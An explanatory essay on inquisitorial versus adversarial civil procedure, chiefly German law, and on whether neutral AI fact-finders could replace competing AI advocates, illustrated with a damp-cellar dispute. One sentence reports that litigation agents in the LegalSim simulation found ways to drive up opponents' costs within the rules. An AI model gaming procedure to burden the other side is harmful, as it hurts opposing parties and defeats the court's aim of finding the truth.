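# Inquisitorial procedure and neutral AI fact-finders as an alternative to competing AI advocates

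## What is inquisitorial procedure, and what would a neutral AI fact-finder do?

Before a court can apply the law to a dispute it has to establish what happened, and legal systems divide that work differently. In adversarial procedure the parties gather and present the evidence, and a largely passive judge or jury decides. In inquisitorial procedure a judge or other official leads the gathering or taking of evidence. Lawyers associate adversarial procedure with common-law countries such as England and the United States, and inquisitorial procedure with the civil-law countries of continental Europe, such as Germany, France and Italy. ("Civil law" here means a legal tradition built on codes. A civil case is something else: a dispute between private parties, in any country, as opposed to a criminal prosecution.)

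AI agents can now search documents, draft court papers and argue points of law. The obvious way to use them in court is to give each side an AI advocate, an agent that gathers evidence and argues for that party. Some of this work could instead go to a neutral AI fact-finder, which gathers or assesses evidence for the decision-maker rather than for a party. Courts have long experience of neutral inquiry by humans, some of it bad, and that experience is probably the best guide to how neutral AI fact-finding would work in practice.

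### Two models and the range between them

Thomas (2023), in *Does The Adversarial System Serve Us Well?*, takes the English model from a 1957 judgment by Lord Denning. In Denning's account, an English judge decides the issues that the parties raise and does not investigate on behalf of society. In a civil dispute, the judge may not even call a witness who might clarify the facts. The worry is that a judge who takes over the questioning becomes involved in the dispute and stops seeing it clearly. Denning still considered the judge more than an umpire, because the aim was to find the truth, and the theory was that powerful argument on both sides is the best way to find it.

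Damaška (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, compares how witnesses are questioned under each model in criminal trials. In the adversarial model, each party calls its own witnesses, often after hearing their testimony in the lawyer's office, and draws out whatever helps its case. The opponent then cross-examines them to discredit them or to get testimony that helps its own side. The judge knows almost nothing about the case beforehand, so struggles to ask good questions.

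In the nonadversary version, all witnesses are called by the court rather than by the parties. The judge asks each witness for a narrative, interrupting only to clarify or steer, then asks questions and lets the parties add theirs at the end. The judge needs some idea of the case to ask useful questions, and so typically works from a file that summarises what each potential witness knows. The decision-maker tries to reconstruct the whole story directly, whereas an adversarial judge receives "two alternating one-sided accounts".

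No real court is purely adversarial or purely inquisitorial. Jolowicz (2000), in *Adversarial and inquisitorial approaches to civil litigation*, argues that a civil court cannot be wholly inquisitorial because there is nothing to inquire into until somebody makes a claim against somebody else. It cannot be wholly adversarial either, because nothing in a lawsuit automatically determines the winner. The judge has to use knowledge and experience to decide who should win, and usually asks a few questions too. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Models of Civil Procedure* (2003), Jolowicz could find only one kind of truly inquisitorial situation, in which a policeman arrives at a brawl and asks what is going on.

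Practice is even more mixed than this argument requires. France is the standard example of an inquisitorial criminal system, yet Thomas notes that investigating judges now oversee only a small minority of French criminal investigations, and prosecutors oversee most of the rest. An English inquest into a death officially has no parties, but the lawyers often fight it as hard as any trial. In *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, Cavallini and Cirillo (2022) describe American and Italian civil procedure moving toward each other. American federal judges now hold conferences before trial to narrow the issues, while a 2022 reform in Italy made the parties fix their facts and evidence before the first hearing. Damaška eventually rejected the dichotomy between inquisitorial and adversarial systems in a 1986 book. According to *Comments on Professor Damaška*, he found its boundaries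 imprecise and its implications misleading. The two terms can still describe directions on a scale of how much power the judge has and how much the parties keep, and *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) uses them this way.

### Gathering evidence and finding facts

A single scale combines questions that should be kept separate, though. Damaška had already complained in 1975 that the debate failed to distinguish several questions: who chooses the facts that the court must determine, who collects the evidence, and who presents it at trial. He thought control over choosing the facts and collecting the evidence mattered far more than the style of questioning in the courtroom.

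For AI, the most useful distinction is between fact-gathering, which is collecting and testing evidence, and fact-finding, which is deciding what happened. An English judge finds facts from evidence that the parties gathered, while in France an investigating judge gathers the evidence and other judges find the facts. Thomas points out that the European Court of Human Rights has held that letting an investigating judge sit as a trial judge in the same case breaches the right to a fair trial. A court could likewise give some of the gathering to an AI and leave the finding to a human, so a neutral AI fact-finder, despite the name, need not decide anything. Under the moderate version of the proposal, the AI helps with the work before the verdict, and the judge still decides the case.

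A judge's power to investigate depends as much on the type of case as on the country. The picture of a continental judge as a detective fits criminal cases better, and Cavallini and Cirillo argue that it is wrong for civil ones. In Italian and German civil courts, only the parties may put forward claims and the facts behind them. The judge decides which of the proposed witnesses to hear, questions them, and appoints and instructs the expert. Civil judges can order some evidence on their own initiative, such as a site inspection, but this power is narrow and covers only facts that a party has alleged. Criminal judges have much wider powers. An AI system that investigated whatever it chose would therefore depart from civil procedure in Germany as well as in England.

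### A damp cellar and two AI advocates

Suppose an owner sues a builder for 40,000 euros over a damp cellar. The owner blames the builder's sealing of the outer walls, while the builder blames the drainage, which the owner arranged separately. The builder has site photographs and delivery notes for the sealing compound, and the owner has messages from the contractor who laid the drain. Somebody would have to drill into the wall to see how thick the seal is.

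The owner's AI advocate would read everything the owner holds and ask for the builder's records. It might notice that the delivery notes show too little compound for the area of the walls, and build its case around that. If the drainage contractor once warned the owner that the pipe had too shallow a slope, the advocate would not volunteer the message unless the rules forced it to. The builder's AI advocate would compare the dates of the damp with rainfall records, press for the contractor's messages, and say as little as possible about the compound. The main advantage of this arrangement is that each advocate has a strong motive to find weaknesses in the other's account, but it leaves the judge with two well-made accounts that cannot both be right.

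Competition between AI advocates becomes a problem if one is better than the other. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far the quality of an AI advocate sways an AI judge. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had split, had four language models write arguments for both sides, and presented pairs of those arguments to 20 AI judge set-ups. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits counted. Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge, and between 63% and over 90% in the most lopsided pairings. Large commercial models were swayed less than most of the other judges, but the stronger advocate in the most lopsided pairings still won roughly 66% to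 79% of the time before them.

These were hard questions of law. The effect could well be smaller in a factual dispute like the one about the cellar, which is wet for some physical reason that no argument can change. Human judges may also respond differently. Some persuadability is a virtue, as Suttle and Lillis stress, since a judge whom no argument can move is not listening to the parties. Still, a gap of that size is hard to defend if the quality of a party's agent depends on what the party can pay.

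The side with the weaker agent might not notice its disadvantage. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees. A stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. A lawsuit is very different from an office marketplace, but a builder who loses one is no better placed to see the argument that a better agent would have made.

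AI may also fail to make litigation cheaper. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology explains that legal outcomes often depend on how a party's work compares with the opponent's, so when both sides become more productive, both have to produce more to reach the same result. This also adds to the courts' work. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that, excluding prisoners' cases, the share of US federal civil cases in which someone appears without a lawyer rose from a long-run 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. By mid-2025, the docket entries that such cases generated in their first 180 days were 158% above the pre-AI average. In a sample of complaints, the share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise in filings, and easier filing is a gain for people who could never afford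 a lawyer. But courts still have to read the filings, and the Daily Journal's *Beyond chatbots* concludes that they need to develop their own response.

Thomas quotes the Australian judge Ray Finkelstein, who complains that parties in adversarial cases routinely omit material facts and discredit testimony whether or not it is true. Skilled AI agents could do this more thoroughly than people do. In *LegalSim*, Badhe (2025) found that litigation agents in a simplified simulation discovered ways to drive up an opponent's costs while staying within the rules.

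Under this proposal, one neutral AI system would investigate the facts for the court. Neither party could win by buying a better system, nobody would pay for the same research twice, and the system would have no client to protect. Some scholars believe that German civil judges, who lead the gathering of evidence, have long shown that the human version works. The argument is serious but incomplete, because evidence that competing advocates distort a court's view of the facts does not show that a single inquirer would distort it less.

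### Three forms of neutral AI fact-finder

"Neutral AI" could mean different things depending on who instructs the system, how far it may investigate and who reads its findings.

| Form | Who instructs it | What it may search | Who sees its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investigator | The court, which hands over the dispute as a whole | Whatever it thinks relevant, within the court's own powers | The judge, and the parties if the rules open the file to them |
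| Court-appointed AI expert | The court, which puts set technical questions | The material needed to answer those questions | The judge and the parties, in a report |
| Judge-side assistant | The judge or the court's staff | The case file as it stands | Usually the judge or staff alone |

An AI investigator decides what evidence to look for. In the cellar case, it would read the claim and the defence, ask the builder for the delivery notes and the owner for the contractor's messages, compare both with the rainfall records, and propose a place to drill. It would record the missing compound and the shallow pipe in the same file. It is the only one of the three forms that could take over most of the advocates' evidence-gathering. It also needs the most trust, because there may be no sign of a line of inquiry it never pursued.

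A court-appointed AI expert, or a human expert relying on an AI system, has a narrower job. The judge might ask how much of the water came through the seal and how much built up because the drain failed. A person would take the samples and moisture readings, and the system would analyse them and report its findings. It would not go through the parties' messages or determine what quality of sealing the contract required. It would replace the two rival experts the parties might otherwise hire, but the parties would still do the rest of their work.

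A judge-side assistant organises, summarises or analyses the file, or drafts the decision. For the cellar, it could build a chronology, flag that the builder's dates do not match the invoices, and list what the two sides agree on. It works only from the file, so it will not find the delivery notes if nobody has submitted them. This limit makes it the least ambitious of the three and by far the easiest to introduce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 responding US federal judges used at least one AI tool, 30% of them for legal research. It also reports that a New York courts committee advised that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment.

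Researchers working with judges and staff attorneys of a California court have proposed one such assistant for default judgments, which a creditor can win when the debtor never responds. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The tool described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) would recommend an answer on each requirement and cite supporting passages. In the paper's experiment, people using the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than people working without it. The debtor in these cases has no advocate, human or AI, so the assistant would do some of the checking that an opponent would have done.

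The arguments for neutrality therefore do not support all three forms equally. If the owner's agent is much better than the builder's at finding documents, a judge-side assistant will organize the evidence but leave it lopsided. The assistant may help the judge see past the better rhetoric, but only an investigator could find what the weaker agent missed.

### What the parties might lose

Suppose the AI investigator asks the water company for its records and learns that a public main under the street was leaking all winter, which neither party has mentioned. Perhaps neither knew, or the owner knew and preferred to sue a builder with good insurance. Party autonomy is the parties' power to decide whether to sue, over what, on which facts and with which evidence. An investigator that pursues facts the parties haven't raised takes some of that power away. Civil courts in Germany and Italy restrict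 their own judges partly to protect party autonomy.

The other possible loss is resistance to capture. A supposedly neutral body is captured when an interest it should be independent of controls it, openly or secretly. For example, a maker of sealing compound might have supplied much of the data from which the AI fact-finder learned what a sound seal looks like. An AI advocate with the same bias would face an opponent with a reason to expose it.

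## Do judges who lead the taking of evidence do better than competing lawyers?

The best-known argument that judges do better than competing lawyers at leading the taking of evidence is *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure*, published in 1985 by John Langbein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago. Much of the dispute that followed was about what German judges actually do, and two of them have described their work for English-speaking readers. Bohlander, then a judge of the regional court at Meiningen, did so in *The German Advantage Revisited* in 1998. Prahl, of the appeal court at Hamm, did so in *Beware of Judging a Book just by its Cover*, written after a major reform took effect in 2002.

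### How a German civil case runs

In a German civil case, the plaintiff starts by filing a complaint in which they describe what happened in detail and name their evidence, such as a witness or a document. The defendant answers in the same way. If the defendant says nothing about an allegation, the court treats it as agreed. Neither side has to make legal arguments. There is no American-style discovery, the stage before trial in which each party can make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Lawyers rarely talk to witnesses before they testify, partly because German judges distrust a witness who has discussed the case with a lawyer.

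The judge reads all this before the hearing and looks for gaps. Under section 139 of the German code of civil procedure, the judge must discuss the facts and the law with the parties, press them to add detail to insufficient allegations, and get them to name any missing evidence. Before deciding the case on a point that a party overlooked, the judge must raise it and allow a reply. The judge must put these hints on the record, because only the record can later prove that they were given.

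In the damp cellar case, the builder might write only that the drain was badly laid. The judge would ask what was wrong with it and who could confirm that. But the judge could not suggest a new defence, such as that the owner had sued too late, because that would be taking the builder's side.

Appeal courts enforce this duty strictly. Bohlander reports that judges had to tell even professional lawyers more or less explicitly how to repair their case, or risk having to hear it again. One judge dismissed a claim after a crucial witness said he knew nothing about the matter and had no idea why he was there. The appeal court reversed the decision because the judge should have asked again, and more thoroughly, whether the witness knew anything.

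The hearing usually begins with an attempt to settle, in which the judge outlines the case, points out the decisive issues and often proposes terms. If that fails, the judge questions the witnesses, and a well-prepared judge leaves the lawyers little to ask afterwards. The judge dictates a summary of the testimony rather than having it recorded word for word. The witness and the parties may hear the summary played back and correct it, but they usually waive this right. The code is designed for a single hearing, but new points and late evidence often lead to several.

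To accept a disputed fact, the judge must be personally certain enough to have no reasonable doubt, not merely think the fact more likely true than not. The judge then writes a judgment with reasons. The loser pays the court, the experts and both sides' lawyers, but pays for the winner's lawyers at rates from a statutory scale. A plaintiff who claims 10,000 and proves only 5,000 bears half the costs.

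### Working out which facts matter

During their practical training, German lawyers learn the Relationstechnik, a method for deciding what evidence a case needs. The judge first assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks whether the law would then grant the claim. If not, the case ends there, with no need for witnesses. If so, the judge assumes instead that the defendant's version is true and asks whether the claim would then fail. If the plaintiff would win even on that version, the judge again needs no evidence. The judge takes evidence only when the two versions lead to different results, and only on the disputed facts that make the difference.

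Suppose the owner and the builder also disagree about whether the builder started two weeks late and was rude to the neighbours. They could fill days with testimony about this, but the judge hears none of it because the answer would not affect who pays for the damp. The result does depend on whether the seal is too thin and whether the water came through it, so the judge sends an expert to drill.

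Bohlander gives an example that follows the same logic. A driver claims 25,000 marks for a damaged Mercedes. The defendant disputes who was driving, who had right of way, who owned the car and what the repairs cost. The plaintiff offers witnesses on the driving and the ownership but no evidence of the cost. The court calls none of these witnesses, because the claim would fail even if the court believed them all. Under section 139, the judge would normally have to point out the missing evidence first. If the plaintiff offers evidence on every point, the judge starts with how the accident happened and leaves the cost until later. If the plaintiff's own witnesses are unconvincing about the accident, the judge dismisses the claim without hearing the defendant's witnesses.

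### Langbein's argument

Langbein wanted to keep lawyers. He claimed that Germany divides fact-finding between lawyers and judges better than American courts do, and that American courts could learn from it (Bryan, 2003, *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*).

One reason was that American procedure wastes effort. American lawyers question the important witnesses before trial and again at trial. Both sides also have to prepare for every issue that might come up, because a jury hears everything in one continuous trial. A German judge gathers the evidence once and stops when there is enough to decide. Langbein also suggested that American litigators investigate exhaustively when they can charge for the extra work.

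Langbein also thought German evidence was cleaner, and wrote that the coaching of witnesses by American lawyers "disgraces our civil justice". The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore had called cross-examination the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering the truth, a claim Langbein dismissed as "nothing more than an article of faith".

The German judge can also take evidence in whatever order is likely to end the case soonest, starting with any document or witness that might settle it. Surprise evidence does less damage because the party it hurts can respond at a later hearing.

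The German judges, like Cavallini and Cirillo, dispute Langbein's description of the German judge as digging for facts. According to Bohlander, a court will almost never start digging on its own, and a judge who did might face a challenge for bias. Prahl adds that the court cannot call a witness whom neither party has named. So a German civil judge works more like a judge-side assistant with the power to ask questions than like an AI investigator. Even if German courts do very well, that is weak evidence for letting an AI search freely.

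### Gross on the value of inefficiency

Gross (1987), in *The American Advantage*, accepted that German litigation is cheaper and quicker, and asked whether this was a good thing. Slow, expensive courts discourage people from suing, and some disputes may be better settled elsewhere. In Shasta County, California, landowners settled quarrels over straying cattle by local norms that had no systematic relationship to their legal rights and seem to have been more sensible than the law. Insurers likewise developed their own rough rules for small car-accident claims, which almost never went to trial. Inefficient courts also weaken the effect of bad laws.

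Gross was not entirely convinced by this argument and conceded that the burden falls unevenly, because a large company can use delay and expense to extract a better settlement. Prahl reports another reply, that Americans pay for the inefficiency anyway through the longer contracts businesses draft in the hope of staying out of court. AI weakens the argument further, because if an AI advocate can write a complaint in minutes, expense will keep fewer small disputes out of court under either model.

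The warning about fragility is harder to answer. German procedure depends on a small, specialised corps of judges, whereas American procedure spreads the work over many lawyers and jurors, who change from case to case. Gross argued that a corps of incompetent or dishonest judges would produce worse results than the common law could, and would be very difficult to replace. He quotes a remark Langbein passed on to him, that the Italian legal system is like the German one "except that it doesn't work". Langbein admitted that he might prefer American procedure to leaving a lawsuit to some of the judges in Cook County, Illinois. A court that relied on one AI fact-finder would run the same risk to a greater degree, because it would depend on a single system instead of a corps of judges.

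### Does the judge decide too early?

Ronald Allen of Northwestern University and three co-authors attacked Langbein's article in 1988. According to Bohlander's summary, they thought that Langbein's research was too thin to support his conclusions and that an active judge would prejudge the case. A judge has to form a view of the case to know what evidence to call, before anybody can know which point will be decisive. Gross quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller on the same danger. Fuller thought that a first diagnosis quickly hardens into a conclusion, because people pay more attention to whatever confirms it than to whatever contradicts it.

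Allen's group cited Caesar-Wolf's study of how German judges dictate testimony for the record. They took it to show that judges may distort what a witness has said, or even guide the witness to a statement that matches the judge's own view. For example, the cellar owner's neighbour might say that the water seemed to come from the corner near the drain, though it was dark. A judge who already suspects the drain then dictates that the witness saw water coming in near the drain. Nobody has lied, but the record omits the neighbour's doubt, and there is no transcript from which to recover it.

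Langbein replied the same year in *Trashing the German Advantage*. According to Prahl, the reply argues that evidence is more accurate when the judge controls it and lawyers have less chance to coach or bully witnesses. Some critics thought German methods too foreign for American culture. In Bryan's summary, Langbein answered that this objection made a mockery of comparing legal systems and showed the smugness of American lawyers. These points are reasonable, but even if lawyers distort testimony, judges may distort it too.

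Gross had already answered Fuller more directly, arguing that doctors also begin with a diagnosis and that good ones learn to be sceptical of it. An active judge might even be better at testing a hunch than a passive one. Gross claimed no evidence for this, and pointed out that Fuller had none either.

Bohlander concedes that judges polish what witnesses say, often to spare them embarrassment, and he calls this questionable but harmless as long as the meaning stays the same. He also agrees that the view a judge forms in advance determines which evidence the court looks at first. But in his account that view comes from the legal rules on who must prove what, and it can change as the evidence comes in. This is a good defence of how judges choose the questions, but it does much less to show that they hear the answers fairly.

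Appeal is a weaker safeguard now than when Langbein wrote. A losing party could then have the facts heard afresh, but since 2002 the appeal court has had to accept the first court's findings unless specific indications give rise to doubt about them. A breach of section 139 is one of the few grounds for bringing in new facts, so lawyers are keen to claim one, or even to provoke one, according to Prahl. The first judge's reading of the case and wording of the testimony therefore matter more than they did in the system Langbein admired.

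### The same accident, tried twice

Murray's *A Comparative Law Experiment* reports a rare attempt to put one case through both procedures. In spring 1997, students in his Harvard Law School seminar tried a simulated road accident case, based on a real one from Maine, once before a jury and once in the German style. American law governed the claim both times. A college student had hurt his back when the car he was riding in, doing 50 miles an hour in a 25 zone, hit a car driven by a dairy owner. The main question was whether she had stopped at the stop sign and looked.

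The same people played the witnesses and the fact-finders in both trials, but different students acted as lawyers. The lawyers in the jury trial received a complete American pretrial file, including sworn statements and an investigator's report. The lawyers in the German-style trial received only their own client's material and public records such as the police report, and had to write detailed pleadings from these.

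Both trials found the passenger 20% at fault and awarded him $10,000. The amount of work was very different.

| Hours spent | Jury trial | German-style trial |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's lawyers | 32.5 | 8.7 |
| Defendant's lawyers | 32.0 | 10.5 |
| Presiding judge | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Medical expert | 4.1 | 3.2 |

The German-style judge worked about an hour longer than the judge in the jury trial, but the lawyers together worked about 45 hours less. Most of that reduction was in trial preparation, which took each side around 20 hours for the jury trial and no more than four for the German-style one.

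The matching awards are very weak evidence that the two procedures lead to the same result. Murray presided over both trials, and one of the three jurors also sat beside him as assistant judge in the German-style trial. The students had just finished an intensive course in American trial advocacy and had no formal training in German procedure. Some of the hours are estimates, including those for the sworn statements in the jury trial. Murray says that one simple case cannot show an advantage for either system. Still, the gap in lawyers' hours is so large that a similar gap would probably appear in other simple cases.

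The jury trial did uncover a witness's grudge that the German-style trial missed. A neighbour testified that the dairy owner had driven through the stop sign. The neighbour resented the dairy owner for not paying for the shrubs that the dairy owner's car flattened in the crash. In the jury trial, an investigator for the plaintiff had learned this by interviewing the neighbour, and she was questioned in court about her bias. In the German-style trial, nobody had spoken to her beforehand, and nobody thought to ask. This did not affect the outcome, because the judges found the evidence about the stop sign unconvincing anyway. They held the dairy owner liable because she had a clear view down the street and must have failed to look. The omission could have been serious in a case that rested on the neighbour's word.

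### Why there are no error rates

Gross explains that nobody has counted how often each system gets the facts wrong because there is rarely any independent evidence of what really happened to check the judgment against. What a case costs and how long it takes are much easier to measure. Even a count of wrong judgments would not give a fair comparison, because most disputes settle or never reach a court, and the two systems may filter them differently. The count would also have to include bad settlements and good claims that people abandoned. Researchers have run simulated trials, but Gross gives them little weight because students cannot stand in for trained judges and lawyers.

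Both camps make plausible but unproven claims about fact-finding. Langbein believed that German courts were more accurate. Gross accepted the claims about cost and speed but found this one unproven. Defenders of adversarial procedure believe that rival lawyers turn up more evidence because each has a motive to look, but neither lawyer has a motive to look for evidence that doesn't help either side.

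The claim about cost does not extend to civil-law countries in general. Spamann, in *Legal Origin, Civil Procedure, and the Quality of Contract Enforcement*, found no systematic difference between common-law and civil-law countries in the length or cost of procedure in courts of first instance. On a subjective measure of how enforceable contracts are, common-law countries scored above French-type civil-law countries and below German and Scandinavian ones. This does not refute Langbein, who compared only Germany with the United States, but it suggests that how well a country runs its courts may matter more than who questions the witnesses.

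Gross thought German courts were probably more consistent, because professional judges gather the evidence and have to give written reasons. An AI system might be even more consistent. But a court can be consistently wrong, and that would be hard to detect without error rates.

### What an AI could take over

Much of a German judge's preparation looks like work AI could do. The Relationstechnik is close to an explicit procedure in which the judge lists the allegations, marks the disputed ones, tests each version against the law, and identifies which disputes change the result. An AI assistant working for the judge could set this out in a table for every case and flag each allegation without evidence, which would cover a good part of the work under section 139. The tool proposed for default judgments in California does something similar with a fixed list of requirements. A common-law court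 could use such a table without first creating a new profession of judges.

AI could also improve the record. Langbein liked dictated summaries because American transcripts preserve every false start and stammer. A court could now keep the full recording and have an AI draft the summary, with each sentence linked to the testimony that supports it. This would answer much of the objection based on Caesar-Wolf's study if somebody checked the summary against the recording, but they might not, since parties often waive the playback today.

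An AI fact-finder could help most in very large cases. Prahl reports the argument that a single judge, or even a panel of three, may be overwhelmed by a dispute about wrongdoing in an organisation with tens of thousands of employees, whereas teams of American litigators can divide the work. An AI could read all the documents submitted in such a case, but German parties have no general right to make each other disclose documents, so some relevant ones might never reach it.

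Other strengths depend on the judges themselves. Prahl describes section 139 as a thin line between helping a party and taking its side, and thinks many everyday questions about it have no right answer. Judges settle these questions according to their personality and experience, knowing that an appeal court may reverse their decisions and that a party may challenge them for bias. Gross expected the accuracy of judge-led fact-finding to depend mainly on how well a country selects, trains and supervises its judges. An AI has no career to protect, so courts would need another way to hold it accountable.

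Settlement is similar. In Murray's exercise, the judge in the jury trial tried to get the parties to settle but failed, with the plaintiff asking for $20,000 and the defendant offering $10,000. He knew too little about the facts to suggest a credible figure, and he would not be deciding the case. An AI could supply the missing knowledge, but the parties would still want to hear from the person who will decide.

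The danger of prejudgment would remain. If the AI's table left out a dispute that mattered, the judge would call no evidence on it and might never notice. Courts could reduce this risk by giving the table to the parties before ordering any evidence, much as they already put section 139 hints on the record. But this only works if the parties' lawyers read the table critically and look for what is missing. Bohlander says that in his experience as a judge no lawyer ever did that kind of searching, because they relied on the court to tell them what else it needed. If an AI gave them a more complete list, they would probably become even more reliant.

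## What is a civil court forbidden to look into?

An AI that checks the parties' cases for gaps could easily find facts that neither party has raised. In most civil cases, a German judge may not use them because of two principles. Under the disposition principle, the parties start, limit and end the case, and the court may not go beyond what they ask for. Under the production principle, the parties supply the facts and evidence on which the court may rely.

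*Evidence in Civil Law* (Wolf and Zeibig, 2015) compares the subject of a lawsuit to a picture frame and the facts to the details of the picture. In the damp cellar case, the owner chose the frame by suing this builder for 40,000 euros over damp. The delivery notes and the drainage contractor's messages are details, which normally reach the judge only if a party brings them up.

These limits apply to facts, not to law. German judges must know German law themselves and need not accept the parties' view of it, so an AI could research the law for a judge without restriction. But law and facts are hard to separate in practice. Wolf and Zeibig point out that the legal rules determine which facts matter, and the facts determine which rules apply. An AI asked only about the law on damp cellars might soon need facts about the case, such as whether anybody had warned the owner about the drain.

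### Why the law holds the court back

One reason for limiting what a civil court may look into is that people can choose whether, and how far, to enforce their private rights. A creditor who may forgive a whole debt may also sue for only half of it. Stürner's *Ascertainment of Facts* traces the parties' control over facts and evidence to this liberal idea of party autonomy, which he finds in most of the world's systems of civil procedure.

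Another reason is privacy. The owner who sues over a cellar lets the court examine the cellar, but not their bank account or medical history. They might even rather lose a point than prove it with an embarrassing document.

Looking for evidence can also compromise a judge's impartiality, because almost anything the judge finds will help one side. Stürner thinks this is probably part of why some countries are very reluctant to let courts order evidence that no party has proposed.

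The main objection to the production principle is that the parties may not be able to supply the facts. Huang (2003), in *Introducing Discovery into Civil Law*, argues that the principle wrongly assumes both sides can gather relevant information equally well. The owner has to prove that the seal is too thin, but the builder has the delivery notes. Defenders of the continental approach reply that civil courts exist to settle disputes rather than to discover the truth. Huang finds this inconsistent, because the same courts demand near-certainty before they accept a disputed fact and justify this by appealing to truth. The party with the burden of proof therefore needs very strong evidence and has few ways to get it. *Pleading and Cooperation in Private-Law Litigation* (2025) likewise concludes that German rules on pleading and disclosure favour defendants.

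This is a good argument against limiting the parties to their own files, but a weaker one for an AI investigator, because Huang's remedy is to let the parties demand information from each other.

### What a German judge may do unasked

Under section 308 of the German code of civil procedure, the court may not award a party anything it has not requested. According to Lexmea's *§ 308 ZPO*, this includes interest, so an owner who forgets to ask for it doesn't get it. But the court decides who pays the costs of the case even if neither party asks it to.

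Under sections 138 and 288, the court must accept an allegation that the other party admits or does not dispute. Bernstein explains in *Whose Advantage After All?* that this generally holds even if the judge believes the allegation is untrue.

For disputed facts, the rules depend on the type of evidence. Under section 373, only the parties may name witnesses, and they must state the specific facts each witness is supposed to know about. The court then writes those facts into its order, and both judge and witness must keep to them. If the owner names a neighbour to say when the damp appeared, the judge may not go on to ask about the slope of the drain.

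Under section 144, however, the court can appoint an expert or inspect the site on its own initiative. The difference makes some sense, because an expert mainly helps the judge understand facts already in dispute, whereas a new witness may bring in new ones. The judge can also order the production of documents under section 142, but only if a party has referred to them and alleged concrete facts they could prove.

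The European Judicial Network's *Taking of evidence* explains that courts may use these powers to get the parties' case properly presented, but may not set out to discover the facts themselves. Because the parties disagree about the seal, the judge could send an expert to drill into the cellar wall even if neither party asked, but could not have the expert inspect the rest of the house for other defects.

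### Bernstein's "chimera"

In 1988 Bernstein, a Duke law professor who had studied in Hamburg, joined the argument between Langbein and Gross. He made the same objection to Langbein's description of the judge that Bohlander and Prahl made later. He called the idea of the civil judge as investigator a "chimera", and criticised Gross for writing of a separate "investigating judge" with no American counterpart. He argued that people notice the judge asking the questions in court but overlook how much the parties have decided beforehand. He thought neither the judge nor the parties controlled the evidence alone.

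A public commission is the better comparison for an AI investigator. Bernstein cites the Warren Commission on President Kennedy's assassination and the Rogers Commission on the Challenger disaster to show that Americans already trust neutral fact-gathering in matters of great importance. Both commissions could choose their own witnesses and lines of inquiry.

Bernstein may draw the line a little too sharply. Wolf and Zeibig think that judges have more responsibility for selecting the facts than the production principle suggests, and that the court largely decides how far to relax that principle. But they agree that the dialogue between judge and parties has to start from what the parties have written.

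### The French version

In Germany, scholars derived the two principles from the detailed rules, and only the rules bind the courts. France put its principles in the opening articles of its code of civil procedure. Under articles 4 and 5, the parties' claims define the dispute, and the judge must rule on everything they ask for and nothing else. Article 6 makes the parties responsible for alleging the facts that support their claims.

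French judges have more freedom within those limits. Article 7 bars them from relying on facts outside the debate between the parties, but lets them consider facts within it that neither party specifically relied on. If the owner filed a long surveyor's report that mentioned an earlier flood, and both lawyers missed it, a French judge could raise the flood, hear both sides on it and use it in the judgment. Article 10 also lets the judge order any lawful investigative measure without a request from either party, with no exception for witnesses.

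This could matter a great deal for AI, because a system could widen a case simply by reporting what it found. If an AI found a flood mentioned in a bank's records, the flood would be outside the debate at first. But if the court then filed the AI's report and invited comments, the flood would arguably be part of the debate.

The Model European Rules of Civil Procedure, which two law-reform bodies published in 2020, are meant to prevent this. As Stürner describes them, the court may not introduce new facts, but it may suggest evidence to a party and in exceptional cases order it, as long as the parties can respond. It might do so if it suspected that a contract was illegal, or if a party had no lawyer.

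### Formal truth and substantive truth

In German civil cases, the court accepts whatever the parties do not dispute, and lawyers call the result formal truth. The builder can concede a debt they don't owe, because it is their money. Criminal courts must look for substantive truth, or what actually happened, because a defendant does not become guilty by agreeing that they are. A German criminal judge can therefore disregard a confession and call witnesses whom nobody has named.

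Some family cases follow the criminal approach. In disputes over custody or parentage, the court establishes the facts itself and does not have to accept what the parties say, according to the European Judicial Network. The same applies to guardianship and some inheritance matters. Parents cannot bargain away a child's safety as they can their own money. Different rules apply to divorce and some maintenance claims. Wolf and Zeibig add that courts must investigate the facts in disputes with public authorities, including those over tax and social benefits.

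### What the AI finds in the cellar case

Suppose the court gives an AI investigator access to building permits, weather records and the parties' bank records. In the permit file, it finds an inspection report showing that the builder also rewired the cellar and left a cable badly insulated. The bank records show that an insurer paid the owner for a flooded cellar two years before the builder sealed the walls, and the weather records show a violent storm in the week of the flood. The owner has complained only about damp, which they say appeared after the builder's work, and has never mentioned the flood.

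The wiring is outside the case, so the court can't award anything for it. Hinting that the owner should claim for it would probably make the judge look biased, much as hinting that the owner had sued too late would. The judge must ignore the wiring unless it bears on the damp, for example because water is coming in through the cable hole. These rules make no exception for danger, although it is hard to imagine a decent judge keeping quiet about a cable that might start a fire.

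The flood is more difficult because it is relevant. It might have caused some of the damage the owner blames on the builder. The court's options depend on what the builder has said.

If the builder has accepted that the cellar was dry before the work, the court must treat that as true. The court may not use the insurance payment, and hinting at the payment would give the builder a new defence.

If the builder has claimed that the walls were already damp, the judge may ask both parties for details of the walls' earlier condition and have an expert estimate the age of the stains. The judge may rely on the answers and the expert's report. But the judge may not call the insurer's assessor unless a party names them, order the insurance file unless a party has referred to it, or tell the builder to ask about insurance.

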